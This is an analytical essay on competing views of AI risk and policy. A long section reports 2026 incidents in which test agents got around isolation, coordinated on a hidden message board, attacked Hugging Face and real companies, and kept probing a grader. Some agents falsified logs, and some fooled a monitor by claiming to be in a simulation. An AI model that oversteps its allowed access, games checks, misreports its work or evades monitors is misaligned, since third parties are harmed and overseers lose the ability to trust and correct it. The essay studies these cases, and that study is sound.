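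A lead in AI would take time to become a lead in weapons, because factories have to build missile defences and armed forces have to test them. Rivals could steal the model or copy the method, and a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before it did. The scenario also needs a loop strong enough to widen the gap, and the best current estimate is that the loop is weaker than that.

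Even without overtaking any foreign rival, a government that already controls its army and police could use obedient AI to monitor opponents and replace officials who might refuse an order. Aligning the AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent this, and better alignment would make the AI more reliable for these purposes.

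## What did the 2026 incidents with AI agents show?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Within a few weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had reported smaller incidents of their own. Because nobody planned these incidents, they are better evidence of what agents do when controls fail than the earlier blackmail experiments, which researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour.

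### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The designers unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites their estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs the flaw offers no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

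Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and in five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

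At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. METR's investigators revised that account in August, after studying the agents' messages and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Many agents had already found the right flag by a shortcut. But the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they looked for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a main cause, though it agrees that reasoning about the grader kept agents going for days after they had the flag.

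The agents also cooperated. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. Some agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was clearly unethical.

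OpenAI was slow to discover what its agents were doing. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the people who handled an outage on 4 July did not know how much this mattered. They repaired the faults they had found, rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the messages, and let the tests resume. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. An alert led OpenAI to the agents only on 19 July, after they had spent most of a week breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered it was responsible for the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

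METR's account also has weaknesses. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI agents to read most of the records, which were very long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR caught them making errors and could not rule out that they had misled it. The count of agents on the message board comes from a simple text search and is much more reliable than any account of what those agents were trying to do.

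### What Anthropic and AISI found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins at real organisations across six of those runs. In each case the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

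Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company's systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry that programmers install from. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

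In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the records of this incident. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to see whether criminals could misuse them. In 10 of 122 attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model, as quoted in Cyber Daily. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* identifies that model as Mythos 5 and reports that, in the worst case, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, which he rejected. AISI called this its clearest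 example of an agent behaving towards a real person in a sustained, potentially deceptive way that nobody had specifically asked for. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The two figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times the rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

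| | OpenAI | Anthropic's first review | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | About 700 attackers among some 1,200 agents on the message board | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| What counts as a case | Taking part in the attack | Getting into a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action against a real target, even if it failed |
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
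| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, looking back through old records | AISI, while the tests were under way |

AISI's rate would probably be zero by Anthropic's measure, because every attempt failed. Anthropic's review also covered many different tests, including runs in which Claude could have reached the internet but may never have tried, while AISI's 122 attempts were all on two challenges. Anthropic had also told its models that everything around them was simulated, whereas AISI, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI's figures don't give a rate, partly because it has not published how many agents it launched. Its agents also recruited each other, so the 700 attackers are closer to one connected event than to 700 separate decisions.

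### The case that engineers were to blame

People who think advanced AI is a mirage tend to see the incidents as careless engineering described in human terms. In their view, a company gave software a hacking task in a faulty enclosure, and the software hacked systems. Under Rehak's strict definition of an agent, words like "rogue" and "swarm" only distract from whoever set up the test. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe of the main incident, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

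In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with the computer science student Nobel Suhendra, the philosopher Ken Archer (2026) argues that people who fear rogue AI imagine a machine with enough general intelligence to overpower humans but too little to notice when a command has become absurd. A truly general intelligence, he says, would stop and question the command. He calls language models "plot extenders" because they continue a line of action from within and cannot recognize when it no longer makes sense. On this view, the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, so he is not dismissing the technology.

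The agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, which fits Archer's description well. But many of them did raise the question he thinks they cannot ask. One wrote that its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused. It resumed when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Archer could reply that a refusal or a doubt is only another turn of the plot, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would count against his view. The limit he describes also adds to the danger, because software that can break into a company cannot reliably tell when to stop.

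Many security practitioners reach a similar verdict without a philosophical argument. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists signals that the company failed to act on. OpenAI's own findings support them. The company had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but had not switched them on for these tests. The current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as one fault in the supply chain. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have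 prevented them.

Weak security explains how the agents got out much better than it explains why they tried to. Blaming weak security also understates what happened at OpenAI, where some of the flaws were previously unknown, so routine updates would not have fixed them.

### The case that the goals were wrong

Safety researchers concentrate on why the agents attempted the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. It blames missing safeguards, but found that cheating, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals also contributed. Training reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more frequent during a training run that helped produce the main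 model.

This is good evidence for one premise of the autonomous-power argument, that training can produce goals nobody intended. But the goal was already familiar from the boat that circled for points. The agents were also pursuing a good score in a way their developers did not want.

The evidence is more mixed on the idea that most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. But individual agents also volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, which is nearly the opposite of self-preservation. Somebody worried about AI could answer that the group mattered more than its members, as it does for ants. But OpenAI describes a group that often hindered itself, with agents blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

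The most troubling finding is that at least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7 percent falsified some entries. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, though it notes that it could have missed more skilful falsification. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and they did not mention fooling people, but a false record misleads a human investigator just as well.

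### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the security and safety communities. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that the incident was mainly a security problem. They also think known methods would have prevented the attack. But they reject the idea that thirty-year-old security practice is enough for AI agents. They argue that control, which means restricting and monitoring agents whether or not they are aligned, will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They want better research, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They would spend a little extra money on control before alignment, and they would make companies liable for what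 their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan think most safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, because it could go on to do any number of terrible things. They would rather identify the specific harms and defend against each. Hacking has become urgent because agents can do it from start to finish on their own, which is not true of most crimes.

They also list three mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some things than others, so they underestimated how fast it could improve in a field such as hacking.

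The first mistake affects more of their theory than they suggest. Their forecast of gradual change relies on the slow steps between a new model and its use, but none of those steps protected Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in this matter. They had also argued that AI gains power only as people hand over passwords, budgets and authority, but in July the agents took access that nobody had given them. The second mistake weakens their argument that companies would catch a faulty system on minor jobs before trusting it with serious ones, because the attack began in the kind of trial that was supposed to be safe. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that staying in control would need neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. That may still be true, but it now depends on companies doing things that at least two of the leading ones had neglected.

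They say their expectation that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually and in public did hold up. The agents drew worldwide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small, and they credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

They are right about the damage, but the record on detection is less reassuring. OpenAI noticed the agents six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything. Any agents that hid their traces well are also missing from the count. Kapoor and Narayanan mention other cases that surfaced in September, such as OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate, and each late discovery makes the claim "gradually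 and in public" a little harder to defend.

### What would separate the explanations?

In July, Anthropic believed that Claude had attacked real companies only because it had been misled about where it was, and called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. If that was right, correcting Claude's mistake should stop the attacks. Anthropic then tested this by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence.

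Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 attack much less often but hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour. When the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it generally went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the same model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and described two faults in the models: recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. For Mythos 5, at least, the open connection was only part of the cause.

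In a second test, Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack to compare models with different training. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did in 38 percent of runs. This result supports the safety researchers' explanation. It is also mildly encouraging, because developers may be able to train away a fault that comes from training.

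It is less clear whether they are succeeding. In a separate simulation of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 21 percent for the older Opus 4.6. The newest models therefore look much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against using these results to rank its models closely. The newer models did harm only when they said, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

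If the security explanation is right, better controls will end such incidents whatever the models are like. OpenAI found that agents tried to compromise its systems over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. That is an impressive drop for such simple measures, but the same reduction would still leave about seven of 700 attackers, and the July message board began with just one agent asking for help.

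Controls may also depend on alignment more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during its incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of them.

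The biggest unknown is how much further the agents would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes in training. METR covered neither question in its six days at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give it at least eight weeks and access to a much wider range of records. The most direct experiment, running the model that led the attack, was impossible at OpenAI in August because the company had encrypted the model and barred even its own researchers from using it.

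## Which risks does each view put first?

Security practitioners, safety researchers, and Kapoor and Narayanan all took the attack on Hugging Face seriously but blamed different things for it. People disagree about other hazards in the same way. For example, two people can agree that AI will help someone rob a bank but disagree about whether the main problem is the bank, the robber or the AI.

Critics on the mirage side worry most about what companies and public bodies already do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality, and they think most possible disasters would result from what people do with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares put extinction first because nobody could recover from it.

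Specialists don't agree on an order either. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks over three rounds, during which the specialists saw one another's reasons (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each specialist also named their top three concerns for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists, followed by concentration of power on 24 percent.

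The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall probability, such as the 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe that 18 independent 10 percent risks would imply (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). The risks are probably linked, and they never asked the panel for a total. They also counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. The panel's ranking of the risks is therefore more useful than its percentages.

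### Faulty public services

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is among the best-documented cases of harm from a faulty public system. The tax authority used software that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials investigated families with high scores and often demanded a full year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. They wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and drove many deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that year the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

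Critics on the mirage side think the institution in such cases let software make prejudice look objective. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory explains the harm by missing safeguards, as with the sepsis tool that failed in hospitals. By that account, somebody should have tested the scores for bias and given parents a quick way to appeal. People who fear autonomous AI can see a small example of a system optimised for the wrong measure while its users defer to it, but they rank the harm lower because a country can compensate the victims and change the rules.

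The software was simple, so this kind of harm does not depend on advanced AI. A better model would not have prevented it, because much of the damage came from officials who demanded huge repayments for trivial errors. This is good evidence for making accountability a high priority, however AI develops. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked excessive reliance on AI eighth among its top concerns but twentieth by severity. A harm that ruins some families every year can worry people a great deal and still score low on a severity scale that runs up to a million deaths.

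### Jobs, inequality and concentrated power

On all three views, some workers will lose out. On the mirage view, employers use AI to cut costs even where it does the job badly. On the normal-technology view, AI gradually takes over more tasks and its owners keep too much of the gain, though governments have time to respond. On the autonomous-power view, AI could eventually do nearly all work, and workers would permanently lose the bargaining power they get from being able to strike. Employment is weaker among young people in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the first two views about equally well but cannot yet test the third.

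Concentrated power is the closest thing to a shared priority, but people disagree about who would hold it. Mirage critics point to the companies that already own the models and data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a few firms will control a valuable technology. MIRI's manifesto, as Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it, predicts that whichever governments, armed forces or laboratories control superintelligence will briefly gain great power, but that the systems themselves will then become the real centres of power and everyone else will lose.

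Concentrated power may be harder to reduce than some technical risks. Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated that cost-effective precautions would lower its chance of causing a catastrophe from 18 to 11 percent. The estimate for inequality and unemployment with such precautions was also 11 percent. One participant explained that the companies building AI are often best placed to profit from it, which gives them still more power to build it. The panel judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing them. The people who could prevent a harm are therefore often the least vulnerable to it, which is a central complaint of critics on the mirage side.

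### Cyberattack

When AI takes part in a cyberattack, mirage critics blame companies that test or deploy it carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about human attackers and weak defences. People who fear autonomous AI worry that a system will attack without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for a model to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

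AISI had ordered the model to attack and given it a way into the network. Nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence that AI could help a human attacker against a poorly protected organisation, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis. They are much weaker evidence of what AI could do against a bank with its own security team. AISI accordingly advised organisations to take ordinary precautions: installing updates regularly, controlling who has access, and keeping thorough logs.

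But organisations may not have long to follow that advice. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate at which the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of less than threefold. Criminals may soon have these abilities too, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, according to AISI. It does not claim, however, that open-weight models will match the latest jumps as quickly.

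A test in which a model follows orders cannot show whether it would attack without them. In September 2026, AISI examined this separately by simulating supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker tampers with software that other people install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reports that Astra did so in 29 percent of runs, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 percent. So there is also evidence for the risk of agents attacking on their own, although the same weak defences expose a hospital to both agents and criminal gangs.

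### Biological weapons

An engineered virus could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, so people who fear extinction rank this risk very high. They worry about terrorists who use AI and about later AI systems that might use such a weapon themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk as human misuse. Critics on the mirage side doubt that a chatbot adds much to what a search engine offers.

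AISI found that AI models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, but it cautions that knowledge alone is not as useful as an experienced researcher's help in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this knowledge helps beginners. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

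The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated a typical improvement of 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made people worse) to 2.62. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

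More recent warnings concern experts, who may gain more than beginners because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A skilled attacker might also get around some precautions. AISI found in October that excluding dangerous data when training open-weight protein models works, but that users may be able to undo the effect with further training.

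The trial and the warning are compatible, since they concern different people and different models. The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that practical obstacles outside the AI slow people down, but those obstacles are much smaller for someone who already runs a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with experts or with 2026 models, so the case for ranking biological weapons near the top rests more on how many people they could kill than on measurements of how much AI helps people make them.

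### Manipulation

Critics who see AI as a mirage fear that people will trust fluent text generated without regard for truth. Those who see AI as a normal technology worry most that campaigners and fraudsters will use it to persuade people cheaply. Those who fear autonomous AI worry that a system could talk its supervisors into giving it more freedom.

AI has become very good at persuasion, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. When participants could donate any part of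 a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage over the debaters came from its speed and the length of its replies. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up. This supports the mirage critics' worry about text produced without regard for truth, but it also shows that such text can be very effective.

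Researchers are less sure that tailoring messages to each person makes AI much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found a large benefit in a 2024 study, while Hackenburg's team had found only a small one in earlier work. For now, the danger from large numbers of claims seems better supported than the danger from messages designed for one person's weaknesses.

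AI's influence on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the canvassing study found no lasting effect on donations. The researchers paid people to take part, whereas a voter can end the conversation at any time. But a company whose AI talks to the same person every day does not need the effect of any one conversation to last. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if every campaign had equally good AI, the companies supplying it could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for.

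The study is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. But their prediction was narrower and concerned only persuading people to act against their own interest. Giving away a few pence is a very mild case of that. Persuading an engineer to release a dangerous system would involve far higher stakes, and nobody has tested persuasion at that level.

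### Loss of control

People who fear loss of control worry especially about hacking and persuasion because an AI system could use both to escape. They think every improvement in these skills makes the worst outcome more likely, even if nobody has misused it yet. Mirage critics put loss of control last and say that talking about it protects the companies. Kapoor and Narayanan have taken loss of control more seriously since the 2026 incidents, but they treat it mainly as a security problem with specific harms to prevent.

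Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17 percent, or 9 percent with cost-effective precautions. The panel gave similar figures for concentrated power, so these specialists saw misalignment as a real danger but not the only one that matters. They answered before the 2026 incidents, and their estimates could well be higher now. The estimates are for catastrophes, which most people would survive. In an earlier forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

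### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics think the extinction debate itself does damage, because it draws attention to a hypothetical disaster and away from people like the Dutch parents. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK government held its AI Safety Summit that November.

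Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction brings in investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future systems. The second is that these effects distract everyone from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either step. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so he has a stake in the answer.

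In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about present harms, headlines about benefits, or no headlines. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants in every group worried more about these present harms than about extinction.

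The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it disappeared in the third experiment. The findings are therefore strong evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make ordinary people forget about present harms. But five headlines can't show what years of coverage would do, and the experiments didn't test how government ministers divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.

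In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp worry about institutions. They write for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They note that the charity Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship placed an adviser with a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people concerned about extinction have influence, but weaker evidence that they distract from problems such as biased benefits software, because the donors might otherwise have spent the money on malaria or animal welfare.

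Müller and Spielkamp also object to multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because the result outweighs any injustice today. They argue that such probabilities are guesses presented as measurements, and that nobody should trade away basic rights in a calculation. The objection to false precision is fair, but the worry about extinction doesn't depend on future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive now equals 80 million expected deaths, so the size of the probability matters much more than how one values the distant future.

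Others reply that the two concerns usually help each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as support for this. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's account of the study that the debate should not be "either-or". An official who has learned to question a benefits algorithm is better prepared to question an AI company's safety tests. Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but think this fails once people treat extinction as a category above all other harms. They also describe how present harms could lead to extreme ones, with rights violations weakening democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a common threat. That is a good reason for people who fear extinction to care about the Dutch case too.

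Even if these concerns usually support each other, they can compete for limited resources. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, still has to decide where to send them. The ratings in the table are approximate, since people who share a view often rank hazards differently.

| Hazard | Mirage view | Normal-technology view | Autonomous-power view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or discriminatory public services | High: institutions trust software that does not deserve it | High: officials fail to test it and offer no quick appeal | Low: serious, but a society can recover |
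| Job loss and inequality | High: employers cut staff even where AI works badly | High: owners keep too much of the gain from gradual automation | Medium: people may lose their bargaining power for good |
| Concentrated power | High: AI companies profit from inflated promises | High: a few firms or states control a valuable technology | High: owners of superintelligence dominate others, then may lose control themselves |
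| Cyberattack | Medium: companies test and deploy AI carelessly | High: human attackers exploit weak defences | High: AI systems may attack on their own |
| Biological weapons | Low: chatbots add little to what is already online | Medium: people may misuse AI, but still need skill and materials | High: terrorists or AI systems could cause mass death |
| Manipulation | High: people believe fluent text that is indifferent to truth | Medium: campaigners and fraudsters can persuade more cheaply | High: AI may win over the people who supervise it |
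| Loss of control | Low: talk of it hides the companies responsible | Medium: companies neglect security and restrictions on agents | Highest: capable systems pursue goals that nobody intended |

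## What policies follow from each view?

A government that worries most about faulty benefits software will pass different laws from one that worries about an AI system nobody can switch off. But a forecast can't justify a law by itself. Laws leave people with less money or freedom, and two people who expect the same future may disagree about whether the loss is worth it and who should bear it.

### Using the laws that already exist

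If general or autonomous AI is not coming, no agency is needed to oversee it. AI is then a product that companies oversell, and governments have long dealt with such products. Consumer law forbids companies to advertise abilities that their products lack. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission used it against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. Labour law can make employers tell staff how software monitors and ranks them. Privacy law can stop an agency from using personal data to discriminate, and the Dutch tax authority had to pay a fine for doing so.

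Competition law can limit the power of the companies that sell AI. Ramzanali (2025) argues in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that cloud computing raises more immediate economic concerns than chips do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the cloud market and are expanding into other parts of the AI business, so they can favour some AI developers over others when they allocate computing power. A regulator could require them to offer all customers equal terms, or block a merger. Ramzanali regards AI as both powerful and normal, so support for this policy extends beyond people who think AI is a mirage.

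When buying software, a skeptical government agency would make the seller prove that the system works on the agency's own cases before paying, and would compare the results with those of a simple formula or an experienced clerk. Such a trial would have exposed Epic's faulty sepsis tool. The contract would let the agency cancel, and a named official would have authority to reverse the system's decisions.

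Müller and Spielkamp add fundamental rights impact assessments. Before using a system, an organisation would work out whose rights the system could infringe and how badly, and consult the people affected. Müller and Spielkamp treat AGI as something a society may promote or avoid, like any other policy outcome, and object to plans that assume it will arrive.

Existing law usually works only after the harm, and only if the victim finds out what happened. The Dutch parents, for example, waited years. Enforcement agencies would need engineers and money even if legislators never passed another AI law.

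People who hold the mirage view can also disagree about how much protection the public should get. Someone who thinks AI is useless could conclude that customers will soon stop buying it, so the state doesn't need to intervene. The case for intervening also requires believing that the state owes protection to people who had no choice about AI being used on them, such as benefit claimants. Some skeptics also support special rules for powerful AI. The Persuasion essay that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction still calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, much as governments have done with aviation.

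### Preparing for harm and helping AI spread

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can identify most of AI's risks before people start using it, so they favour resilience over trying to predict and prevent each harm. For example, a hospital that keeps offline backups and practises working on paper can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker was an AI agent or a person.

Many of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology" would be useful whichever of the three views is right, including early warning systems, a duty to report harm, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. But the paper also supports open releases of AI models and competition among regulators, and admits that both would make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing these two policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

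In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe ways to defend the targets of attacks. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help using AI to find their weaknesses, and governments would pay bounties to people who report flaws in ordinary software, not only in tech companies' products. Against biological weapons, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tighter tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make something dangerous with AI's help so the authorities can find the gaps.

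They also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI. Researchers know little about how criminals use it, because the main public database of AI incidents draws on news reports and so reflects what journalists found interesting. Governments could fund better research, including joint projects by people who disagree about AI, and require companies to report how people use their products.

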